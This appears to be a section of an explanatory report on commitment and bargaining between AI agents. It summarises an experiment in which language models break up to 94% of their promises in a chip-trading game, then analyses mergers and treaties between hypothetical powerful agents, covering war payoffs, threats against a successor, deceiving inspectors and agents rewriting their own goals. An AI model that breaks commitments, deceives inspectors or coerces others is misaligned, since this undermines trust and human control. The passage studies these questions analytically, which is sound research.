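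In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own terms. Two copies of the same model had to cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. They started with different colours, so they often needed each other's chips. The researchers tested six models on 80 boards. On half of the boards, one player could finish alone and the other needed help, which gave the first player a much better outside option.

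Without contracts, players could promise to pay for each other's moves but didn't have to keep their promises. On average, they broke 32% of them. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. In one type of contract, the players agreed in advance which squares each would pay for, and software then made the payments. This raised their joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

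The wording of a contract also affected the results. On boards where each player needed the other, both players finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with the automatic version. When the terms stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted them, the figure was 46%. The players seem to have relied too heavily on these contracts and neglected other trades they needed.

On the unequal boards, automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. In about half of these contracts, each player paid for the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed chances to exploit the stronger position. Contracts that transferred points were often more lopsided, and stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it demands came out 7.4 points ahead on average. So even with full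 enforcement, the form of the contract affected how much the stronger player could profit from its outside option.

These games can show how particular models behave with and without binding promises. The researchers' software determines in advance whether promises are binding, so the games can't show whether superintelligent agents could bind themselves. The players can't hide chips from the software, copy themselves or attack whoever enforces the contract, and Wyse and colleagues leave renegotiation for future work. More capable agents would presumably be better both at inspecting a successor and at deceiving an inspector, and the experiments don't indicate which ability would improve faster.

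### Full merger, partial merger and treaty

How much of their ability to exit the agents keep depends on what they hand over to the successor. In the table, each agent's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total force. If one parent attacks, the other parent and the successor fight it together, and the attacker gets nothing if it loses.

| Deal | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | Shares for A that beat war |
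|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | No longer available | No longer available | 0 to 100 |
| Partial merger in which each keeps half its forces | 24 | 16 | 24 to 84 |
| Treaty in which each keeps all its forces | 48 | 32 | 48 to 68 |

In a full merger that meets all four conditions, no outside option remains after signing. The terms could still change if the successor's goals drifted or a third agent forced it to make concessions, but A's old military advantage over B would no longer affect the terms. If the parents can't verify that they have met the conditions, they have to plan for a partial merger.

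In a partial merger, each parent keeps its outside option, but that option is worth less. With half its original forces, A has a 30% chance of defeating the successor and B together, so war is worth only 24 units to it. A 30-70 division would fail as a treaty, because A could get 48 units by fighting, but it could last in a partial merger, where A's share of 30 is more than the 24 it could get from war.

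This depends on the successor punishing an attacker. Suppose instead that the successor's only goal is to divide whatever it controls 58-42. If B attacks, it has a 20% chance of winning all 80 units that survive the war. If B loses, the successor gives it 42% of the 80 units, or 33.6. B therefore expects 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 33.6 = 42.9 units from attacking, slightly more than the 42 it gets by keeping the peace. With such a successor, only divisions that give A between about 54.5 and 55.6 units would stop both parents from attacking. The parents would have to write the punishment into the successor's goals, since it would otherwise have no reason to punish an attacker after the war.

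Even a retained weapon that couldn't win a war might let a parent threaten the successor, like the doomsday buttons described earlier.

In a treaty between separate agents, each agent keeps its full outside option, which changes with the balance of power. Inspections can show B that A is growing stronger but can't stop A from using its strength. The agents could reduce this risk by giving some of their forces to an enforcer they build together. If each contributed half, and the enforcer punished whoever broke the treaty, the same range of terms would last as in the partial merger, even though the agents still managed their own resources.

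An agent could also change its own goals so that it valued keeping the treaty and no longer wanted to leave, even though it still could. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents might choose their future preferences strategically, because adopting different goals can sometimes help an agent achieve its present ones. The other party would still have to verify the change, and anyone who controlled the agent, such as the company running it, might be able to reverse it.
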